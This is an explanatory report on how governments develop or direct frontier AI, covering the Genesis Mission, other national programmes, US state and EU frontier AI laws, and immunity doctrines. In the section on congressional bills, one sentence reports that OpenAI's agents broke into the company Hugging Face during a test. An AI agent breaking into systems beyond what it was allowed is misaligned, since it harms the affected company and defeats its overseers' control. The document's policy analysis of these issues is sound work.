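# Regulating frontier AI developed by governments: oversight of contracted and state-run programmes

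## What is government-developed frontier AI, and who is building it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies have built nearly all of these models, and lawmakers have written most of the rules for them with those companies in mind. Governments also buy the models, pay companies to alter them, lend supercomputers and data to outside teams, and, in a few countries, train models in their own institutes. Government-developed frontier AI covers only the cases in which a state decides, itself or through a contractor, what frontier model to build and how to build it.

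A developer is the body that trains a model and decides how to build it, not one that only uses it. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and a copy works as well as the original.

An inspector general is an official inside a US agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both the agency head and Congress. Companies have no equivalent, so moving AI development into an agency could bring more scrutiny. However, sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue or regulate a government without its consent, can weaken accountability. An injured person who could sue a company may have no case against a federal department.

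### The range of arrangements

An agency's most limited option is to buy access to a company's model, which it uses over a network much as a bank or law firm does. It can also pay the company to adapt an existing model by training it on the agency's material or fitting it to the agency's secure computers. Or it can commission a new model. An agreement to develop a new model, or to substantially adapt an existing one, is a development contract.

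The next arrangement is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, a public facility that a company or university runs day to day. Sixteen of the US Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories work this way. The University of Chicago, for example, manages Argonne National Laboratory through a company it set up for the purpose. The state-run project is at the far end of the range, with a public body that sets the research aims, controls the work and holds the model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive field. The design includes a board with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. The paper takes no position on whether such a project would be wise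 or likely.

Three questions sort these arrangements: who sets the aims, who employs the researchers, and who holds the weights.

| Arrangement | Who sets the aims | Who employs the researchers | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access | The company | The company | The company |
| Paying for adaptation | The company for the base model, the agency for the changes | The company | Usually the company; the agency may get a copy |
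| Commissioning a new model | The agency, through the contract | The company | Whichever party the contract names |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The agency, often on the laboratory's proposal | The contractor | The laboratory, normally on government computers |
| State-run project | A public body | A public body, perhaps with contractors | A public body |

Each answer matters to an overseer for a different reason. The body that sets the aims can change or drop them. The employer gives the orders, and its legal status determines which staff protections apply. The holder of the weights can keep running the model after the other party leaves the project.

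In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue for publicly owned and operated AI, and one of their main reasons is that the government needs its own technical staff. They contend that decades of contracting out left the federal government dependent on expensive consultants and short of expertise. Technical staff on the public payroll could build systems and also judge what private suppliers offer. Without them, an agency may set a project's aims on paper while the contractor's engineers make the important decisions.

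Sitaraman and Pascal also divide AI into layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. A government can own one layer and rent another. For example, it may own some of the world's largest supercomputers but depend on a company for the model that runs on them.

### Why paying is not the same as developing

A model is not government-developed just because public money supports it. An agency that spends a hundred million dollars on access to a commercial model has no more say over its training than a customer who spends twenty dollars. Research grants give the government somewhat more say, but the recipient usually keeps the results. In the Genesis Mission, the American AI-for-science programme described below, teams typically own what they invent and the government receives rights to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

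Companies, in turn, had pledged $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help to the same programme by November 2026, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Funding is therefore a poor test of who the developer is, because it would make those companies joint developers of a federal programme that they do not direct.

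A better test is whether the paying agency could change the training plan or halt the run, and whether the people doing the work would have to obey. The agency can have that power under a contract, or because the government is the developer's only large customer and gets its way without a contract clause. An overseer therefore has to look at both the contract terms and the relationship, because the size of the payment reveals very little about who has control.

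### The Genesis Mission

In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). In the order, he compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out, and gave general leadership to his science adviser. The Secretary must operate a shared platform of supercomputers, datasets and software, on which researchers are to train "scientific foundation models" (broad models for a scientific field) and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's Under Secretary for Science, directs the mission. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

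The state sets the aims, but the researchers come from several kinds of organisation. The Department of Energy announced the first large round of selections, covering 278 projects, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Even in the national laboratories, most scientists work for a contractor and are not civil servants.

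The most capable models on the platform belong to companies. At a demonstration in July 2026, officials showed a "Model Access Gateway" that lets a researcher pick a frontier model and start work without a separate purchase, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the start-up Reflection AI is to supply the national laboratories with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Argonne runs a service for outside scientists that offers models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside AuroraGPT, a model from its own research programme, according to TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026). Argonne holds the weights of these models, since it runs them on its own machines, but it had no part in training the company models.

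The laboratories also build models. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects, including $30 million to Argonne for a model-building consortium. The consortium, ModCon, has a director from Argonne and a deputy from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *ModCon AIExpo* (2026) lists a "self-improving models harness" among its planned products, as well as work on safety and evaluation. ModCon is an example of the contractor-operated arrangement, but its declared purpose is scientific work, and neither the department nor the laboratories have claimed that it has produced a general-purpose model to match the leading companies' best.

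The sums around Genesis need care, because they overlap and cover different periods:

- About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, as FedScoop reported in the same article as the industry total.
- The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. Both chambers of Congress refused, and a Senate draft proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices.
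- Twelve larger "Phase II" projects were to share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which put the first-year total at 297 projects.
- In October 2026 Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, counted Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the donors. Nvidia's $1 billion for American science runs over five years, as Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, noted.

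Gil has disputed reports that his office diverts other research money to the mission, Zhang wrote in November.

The department comes closest to the scale of a frontier company in computing power. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is adding two systems, Lux and Discovery, which Jamison (2026) described in *The Genesis Mission* as part of the same effort. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) tied the promised speed-up in discovery to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies.

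#### Genesis-Science-1

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and laboratories to contribute to a Genesis project, a family of open-weight models for science, of which Genesis-Science-1 would be the first. Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) assigns the lead in model development to Arcee, a private American company, which secures the computing power, curates the data and trains the model. Scientists at the national laboratories supply material, define representative tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. The Department of Energy (2026) is therefore misleading when it calls the model "its first open-weight model for scientific research" on the initiative's website.

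By the three questions, Arcee and the department share the aims, Arcee employs the people who train the model, and anyone can hold the weights once they are public. Public weights suit the laboratories, which can keep one version for years and run it on their own computers without depending on a supplier. They also mean that neither Arcee nor the department could recall the model if somebody later found a dangerous ability in it. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* concedes that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, testing and audit logs. Each institution that runs the model has to enforce these itself.

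In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee promised a model of the "trillion-parameter class" before the end of 2026. Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights, and Arcee's earlier Trinity Large had 400 billion. The total is weak evidence of how close a model is to the frontier. Trinity Large, for example, is a sparse model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters at each step, so it can have a large total but need only a modest amount of computation. Any ranking of the new model will be a guess until independent testers have the finished version.

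#### What oversight Genesis publishes

The President's order requires the Secretary to report to him each year through the science adviser and the budget office. The report must cover the platform's status, integration across laboratories, users, research results, partnerships, and any further authority the mission needs. The list does not include dangerous capabilities, safety tests or incidents. The order does not require anyone to send the report to Congress or publish it.

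More has appeared at the working level. Gil said that teams had attacked and defended their own systems from the first day, in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. ModCon has released free guidance on AI safety, agent monitoring and data governance, as ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) reported. For Genesis-Science-1, contributions pass through five "gates", which cover scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, technical integration and final selection. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and resource use, and the model will have no blanket access to department systems. These are sensible measures. They are also measures that the programme applies to itself, and the five gates govern what goes into the model; they are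 not a decision on whether the finished model is safe to release. (How the national laboratories fared under self-regulation in their nuclear work is a subject for a later section.)

### Programmes in other countries

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to compete to build "sovereign" foundation models, meaning models that do not rely on foreign ones. The government set aside about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) and supplied chips, data and help with recruitment. It wanted the models to reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models, so it was aiming slightly behind the frontier.

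In January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first elimination. Naver had used parts of a Chinese model, so it failed the originality test. The remaining entries ranged from about 100 billion parameters (Upstage) to 519 billion (SK Telecom). The companies employ the researchers and control the weights, but the ministry has real leverage because it can threaten to withdraw its support. The published judging gave outsiders some view of the contest, but entries were reportedly eliminated for their performance and originality, not because they were dangerous.

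Three public institutions built Switzerland's Apertus: the federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using up to 4,096 processors of the public supercomputer Alps. The parent research initiative had a grant of 20 million Swiss francs in addition to its computing time. Academics set the aims, and no ministry directed the design.

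A common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, puts the training of the larger Apertus model at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Apertus therefore used about one-sixteenth of the computation that counted as frontier scale in American policy two years before its release. The universities were more open than nearly every other developer, publishing the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the data. Outsiders can check much of their work without asking permission but have no power to order changes.

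In Abu Dhabi the state is more clearly in charge. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, employs its own researchers and decides which weights to release. Its Falcon models count as state-run on all three questions. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb. It led a prominent ranking of open models when it appeared, but companies' models have long since overtaken it, and the institute's later releases have mostly been much smaller. No reliable public figure exists for Falcon 180B's cost. The institute publishes technical documentation and licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but these contain little about who supervises the institute.

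China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the state also backs laboratories. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, backed by the city government, released Intern-S1, a scientific model with 241 billion parameters, in July 2025. It built the model on the weights of Qwen3, from the private company Alibaba. A successor released in February 2026 has about a trillion parameters. Both are strong open models for science, but their general capabilities fall short of the frontier, and it is unclear how much the laboratory spent on them. In 2025, the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI issued a risk management framework that sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and the laboratory has published tests of models against such risks. The framework is voluntary, and the laboratory judges its own compliance.

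### The call for a new Manhattan Project

None of these programmes matches what the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed in November 2024. As Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it, the Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Its concrete proposals were closer to procurement than to the secret federal laboratory this comparison suggests. It recommended multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating for their supplies. On the range set out above, that is a very large set of development contracts.

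Congress had not created such a programme by late November 2026. The Genesis Mission adopted the Commission's comparison a year later, but its aim is to speed up science, and Congress has so far resisted the budget the White House wanted for it. In October the department applied the term "Super Intelligence" to projects including a simulation of a fusion device and a database of RNA structures. These projects may be excellent research, but they are not evidence that the department is building a general system more capable than people. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, announced the same month, is a way of directing private companies.

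No state-run project at the frontier is publicly known, in the United States or elsewhere. Some state-run programmes do develop models, most clearly in Abu Dhabi, but those models are behind the best systems. Some government work is also secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, is responsible for the classified AI development in Genesis, as Jamison reported, and outsiders cannot tell how large its models are or who trained them. A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a government would struggle to hide one completely. It could more easily hide what a visible data centre was training, or its adaptation of a model that a company had already built.

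## Why do existing AI laws assume a private developer?

Lawmakers began writing rules for frontier models in 2023, when companies were training all the models that worried them. The laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois regulate companies. The states also face a constitutional limit, since they cannot regulate a federal agency without the consent of Congress. The European Union's AI Act covers public bodies as well, at least formally.

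### The first rules

An influential early proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed safety standards for frontier developers, registration and reporting to help regulators anticipate new developments, and enforcement powers that might extend to licensing. They named abuse of government power as a risk but aimed their proposals at private developers, with governments as the regulators.

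President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the reporting idea into practice in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over private industry, so its reporting duty fell on companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about its plans, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Other parts of the order covered how agencies managed the AI they used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold survives in state law, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes.

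Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a working group, and a narrower bill followed its advice. An analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its main tool. The bill focuses on companies because, according to the legislature's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently. The law made this industry practice mandatory, and no government laboratory had a similar practice that the law could copy.

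### Who is covered, and what triggers the duties

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first of three similar state laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its present form in March 2026, when Governor Hochul signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, followed in July. The European rules are in the 2024 AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into their own products.

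| Law | Who counts as developer or provider | What triggers the duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | A "person", undefined | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | A person, company or other nongovernmental body | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
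| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027, some duties from 2028) | As in New York | As in California | As in New York |
| AI Act, European Union (model rules since August 2025) | A person, company, public authority, agency or other body | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties for the most capable, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

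In the three states, anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will also require an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states does.

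The three states' fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that crosses the computing threshold but has little revenue has reporting duties, but does not face these fines if it ignores them. Arcee, the company training Genesis-Science-1, could be in this position if the finished model is big enough.

### A company training a model under a federal contract

Suppose a federal agency pays a large AI company to train a new model in the company's own data centre. Under all three state laws, the company is the developer because it trained the model, regardless of who paid, who set the aims or who will keep the weights. Adapting a model can also count as development, because a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model needs its own report.

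The timing of that report is less certain. The duty arises when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party such as the agency. But all three laws exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so an agency could spend a long prototype phase with a model before the company has to publish anything. The duties to report incidents and to summarise internal risks do not depend on deployment.

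Secrecy is also a complication. The company may redact its published documents to protect national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe what it has removed. An Illinois auditor is entitled to unredacted material, although the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises. Federal law would still prevent an auditor without a security clearance from reading classified parts.

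California defers further to the federal government. Under section 5(d) of SB 53, if a federal body's contract with a frontier developer "strictly conflicts" with the act, the contract prevails on that point. A clause that forbade the company to publish anything about the model would therefore override the act's duty to publish. The exception covers the whole act, including its protection for staff who report dangers. A federal agency can in effect exempt a developer from parts of the act through the terms of the contract, and California has no say in the negotiation.

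The word "strictly" limits the exception. If the contract does not mention publication, there is no conflict and the company must publish. Informal pressure from an important customer does not count either, because the exception depends on the contract's terms. The New York State Legislature included no such clause, and neither did the Illinois General Assembly in its developer rules. A company facing contradictory orders in either state would have to argue from federal law.

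All three legislatures also excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion most naturally covers what an agency does with a model. If a military unit lawfully used one for a cyberattack, the developer's framework would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. A contractor might argue that its training work is also federal activity. That argument seems weak, because California's exception for federal contracts would be largely redundant if all contracted work were already outside the law.

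### A federal agency training the same model

If the agency instead hires the engineers and trains the model on its own computers, it has no duties under the New York and Illinois laws. Both define a developer as a "person", and the list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

California's text is less clear because the legislature did not define "person". California courts have often read such general words to exclude government bodies where including them would interfere with sovereign powers. Even if a court included the agency, most of the law would not apply to it. The stricter duties and the fines depend on gross revenue, and an agency gets most of its money from Congress. An agency that used the model only internally would not be deploying it to a third party either.

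Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue. The change was meant to narrow the group of companies with the heaviest duties, but it also removed a test that suited public bodies better, since an agency can use a great deal of computing power without having any sales.

States had more freedom to regulate their own institutions, and no constitutional rule prevented New York or California from applying its safety duties to its own public projects. New York chose to exempt the Empire AI consortium, a computing project for the state's research institutions, along with academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California's SB 53 regulates companies and also provides for a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably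 within the University of California, but it does not say whether a university that trained a frontier model on that cluster would be a "person" under the act.

### How far immunity protects contractors

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. The Supreme Court traces the doctrine to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which barred Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that the state could not require a postal employee to get a state licence before driving a mail truck. On the same principle, California could not require the Department of Energy to file a safety framework before training a model.

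Congress can allow states to regulate federal agencies, but courts require it to do so in clear terms. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations of waste law at a uranium plant. Later that year, Congress amended the hazardous-waste statute to allow such fines. It has passed no similar law for AI.

Private contractors have much weaker protection from state law than the federal government does. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed New Mexico to tax companies working there for the Department of Energy, even though the federal government would bear the cost. A contractor is a separate business and generally has to obey the same laws as other businesses.

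*United States v. Washington* (2022) shows a limit on states' power to regulate federal contractors. Washington State had made it easier for sick workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site, to win compensation, by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law applied only to people who worked at the site for the United States, directly or through a contractor. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it put costs on the federal government and its contractors that other employers in the state did not face. A contractor therefore could not use the decision to escape a law that treated everyone alike.

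SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to every company above their thresholds and do not single out federal contractors for heavier duties. A company training a model for an agency in its own data centre would therefore gain little from the Washington decision.

SB 315 could cover the company that runs Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, for the Department of Energy. The company is a "person" under the law. Its parent, the University of Chicago, has revenue in the billions, which counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold because the law includes affiliates. If Argonne trained a model above the law's threshold for frontier models, the law as written would make the company a large frontier developer, which would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

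The Constitution would probably prevent a state from applying SB 315 to a model trained at a federal laboratory. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), which concerned a contractor-run nuclear plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court repeated that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even if a private company does the work. The contractor still lost, because Congress had clearly allowed the state law. Congress has not done so for SB 315. The same company could therefore have to follow SB 315 for a model it trained for itself but not for one it trained at a federal laboratory.

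Disputes are most likely over the agency's instructions. Suppose a company's published framework requires it to pause training after a dangerous test result, and the agency orders it to continue. Failing to follow the framework would breach all three laws. If a state attorney general sued, the company could argue that the state was trying to overrule a federal decision. It could cite *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), in which a federal appeals court blocked California from applying its ban on private detention centres to federal immigration contractors, because the ban would have given the state control over how the federal government detained people. The attorney general could reply that the state was only requiring the company to keep its own written promise. No court has decided such a case about AI, and the outcome may depend on whether the order was a term of the contract.

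### Where Europe departs from the pattern

The EU definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies. It covers a body that develops a general-purpose model, and also one that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. A ministry that commissioned a model from a company and released it under the ministry's name would be the provider, even if its staff had done none of the training. This definition comes closer to addressing who controls development than anything in the American state laws.

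The EU AI Act's reach is limited because it is triggered by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that sells a model to a European ministry does this. A public laboratory that gives its weights away could argue that it does not, since the activity may not be commercial. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

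The Act may cover a model that an authority trains and keeps for itself. Its preamble suggests that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception is for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A benefits office that used its own model to decide claims would probably be covered, while an institute that used one to sort its own files probably would not. The preamble guides interpretation but does not bind like the articles, so much of this will remain unsettled until there is a test case.

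In the two American examples, whether the European rules apply depends on where the model is supplied. They do not apply if the contractor delivers its model only to a US agency in the United States, or if the agency trains and uses its own model there. If the contractor or the agency supplied its model commercially in Europe, it would become a provider, but the European Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a foreign government that claimed immunity.

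The EU AI Act's rules for fining public bodies are inconsistent. For most breaches, such as misuse of a high-risk system, each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and €750,000 for other breaches. A separate article on general-purpose models lets the Commission fine "providers" and makes no exception for public ones. An authority without turnover would face that article's fixed ceiling of €15 million.

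That is a small sum for a programme able to train a frontier model, and it would come from public money. The Commission's other powers, which do not depend on the provider having shareholders or sales, may matter more. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026.

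No publicly known state-run model has tested the strictest duties in the EU AI Act. The larger Apertus model and Falcon 180B were both trained with fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can write rules that bind both federal agencies and their contractors. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with three colleagues in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* gives its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and its sponsors present it as a law for companies. One of them, Scott Franklin, said it focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin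 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it. The duties include publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to review by independent verification organisations. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to a frontier developer if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

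A contractor could not invoke intergovernmental immunity against this bill, because the doctrine limits states and not Congress. But a bill needs clear language to cover a federal agency, because the Supreme Court held in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) that the word "person" in a federal statute normally excludes the federal government. Enforcement would also be awkward, because the Attorney General would be suing another part of the same executive branch and the Secretary of Commerce would be giving orders to, say, the Secretary of Energy.

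The bill would also affect contractors. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If federal duties replaced the state ones, most of the officials enforcing them against a contractor would work in the same executive branch as the agency that hired it. The main exception would be the state attorneys general who opted in.

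The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen many state rules on AI development for three years. Lawyers at DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the freeze could cover the three frontier laws. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft among committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but the FRONTIER Act went mainly to Energy and Commerce. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for faster action and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

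Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was unclear what shape AI legislation would take and that states might move faster than Congress. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a rival approach, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The department has the computers and security-cleared staff to do this testing. But it also directs the Genesis Mission, so it would be testing companies' models while sponsoring its own, and a state-run project at the department would need a different examiner.

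A bill in Illinois would give federal agencies another role. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Certain agreements with a federal agency would count as meeting those conditions. If the agency was also the developer's customer, it would have an interest in the model's success as well as its safety.

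### Were the legislatures wrong to start with companies?

The counterargument is that legislators regulated the developers that existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American organisations produce frontier systems, all of them firms. Even now, no state-run frontier project is publicly known. A legislature with few technical staff has good reason to focus on existing developers, and a US state that tried to include federal agencies would have lost in court.

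Ball and Ramakrishnan go further, arguing that rules should apply according to what kind of organisation the developer is, rather than a model's properties, such as the computing power used to train it. They contend that training computation is a poor guide to danger because a model can also gain ability by spending more time on each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many larger models at coding in 2024, although it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold. Computation is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether to include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data. Some risks, such as stolen research secrets or sabotage by an employee, concern the whole organisation rather than any one model.

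The state laws combine the two approaches, with a computing threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote about "large business entities", but much of their reasoning applies equally to a public body, which can also lose research secrets or employ a saboteur. One of their suggested triggers, annual spending on AI research or computing, would also work better than revenue, because a government programme has a budget even when it has no customers.

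Company-focused rules were reasonable when legislators wrote them, but that does not explain why New York exempted its own consortium, or why California lets a federal contract override its safety law. Federal contracts and contractor-run laboratories were already familiar when both states legislated. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and New York's new AI office must suggest changes to its law from 2028. Either body could propose a spending test, or a definition that includes the state's own institutions. Congress would have to make the change for federal agencies, which would be easier before any department has a large programme to protect.

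## How can a government direct a private laboratory without owning it?

A federal official who wants to influence a frontier model does not have to commission it or wait for Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act. Older statutes already let the executive branch put its own orders first and restrict exports. It can also attach conditions to public facilities, take shares in a company, or simply ask for something. (Contract terms and the exclusion of a supplier are subjects for later sections.)

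| Means | What the government can compel | Legal authority | Who reviews the decision | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation | Acceptance of defence orders ahead of other work; information | Defense Production Act | Courts, on whether the order exceeds the act | A written order, usually unpublished |
| Export controls | A licence before foreigners receive the technology | Export Control Reform Act | Courts, on narrow grounds | A published rule or a private letter |
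| Public computers and secure facilities | Nothing, but it can set conditions of use | Each facility's statute and budget; security rules | The agency and its inspector general | User agreements and clearance files |
| Equity stakes | Whatever the shares or the deal allow | Probably a new act of Congress | Congress and other shareholders | The share agreement and company filings |
| Review before release | Nothing, under the order of June 2026 | Executive order and voluntary agreements | Nobody outside the executive branch | Mostly classified or confidential |
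| Voluntary accords | Nothing | None needed | Nobody with power to enforce them | The text and White House statements |

### Priority orders

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept a contract that promotes national defence and perform it before other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, such as by sending scarce chips to one project before another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act to order face masks and ventilators. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", which now includes protecting critical infrastructure.

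Lawyers disagree about how much of this power applies to AI. President Biden's executive order required frontier developers to report to the government, relying on section 705, which lets the President collect information. Opponents argued that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI posed no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found these arguments weak, but noted that the Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey industries. President Trump revoked the order before a court had settled the question.

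Under Title I, an order for priority access to a model that a company already sells would be fairly ordinary, but an order to train a new model, or to supply an existing one without its safeguards, would be harder to defend. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, so the company could argue that it sells no such model. The government could reply that removing safeguards is a small change to an existing product. The company would have some support from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance.

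A priority order under the Defense Production Act must be in writing, with a rating and a delivery date, and the supplier must keep records of it for three years. Auditors can therefore examine both the order and the records. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any later order depends on a later extension.

### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled goods or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a confidential "is informed" letter, without public consultation.

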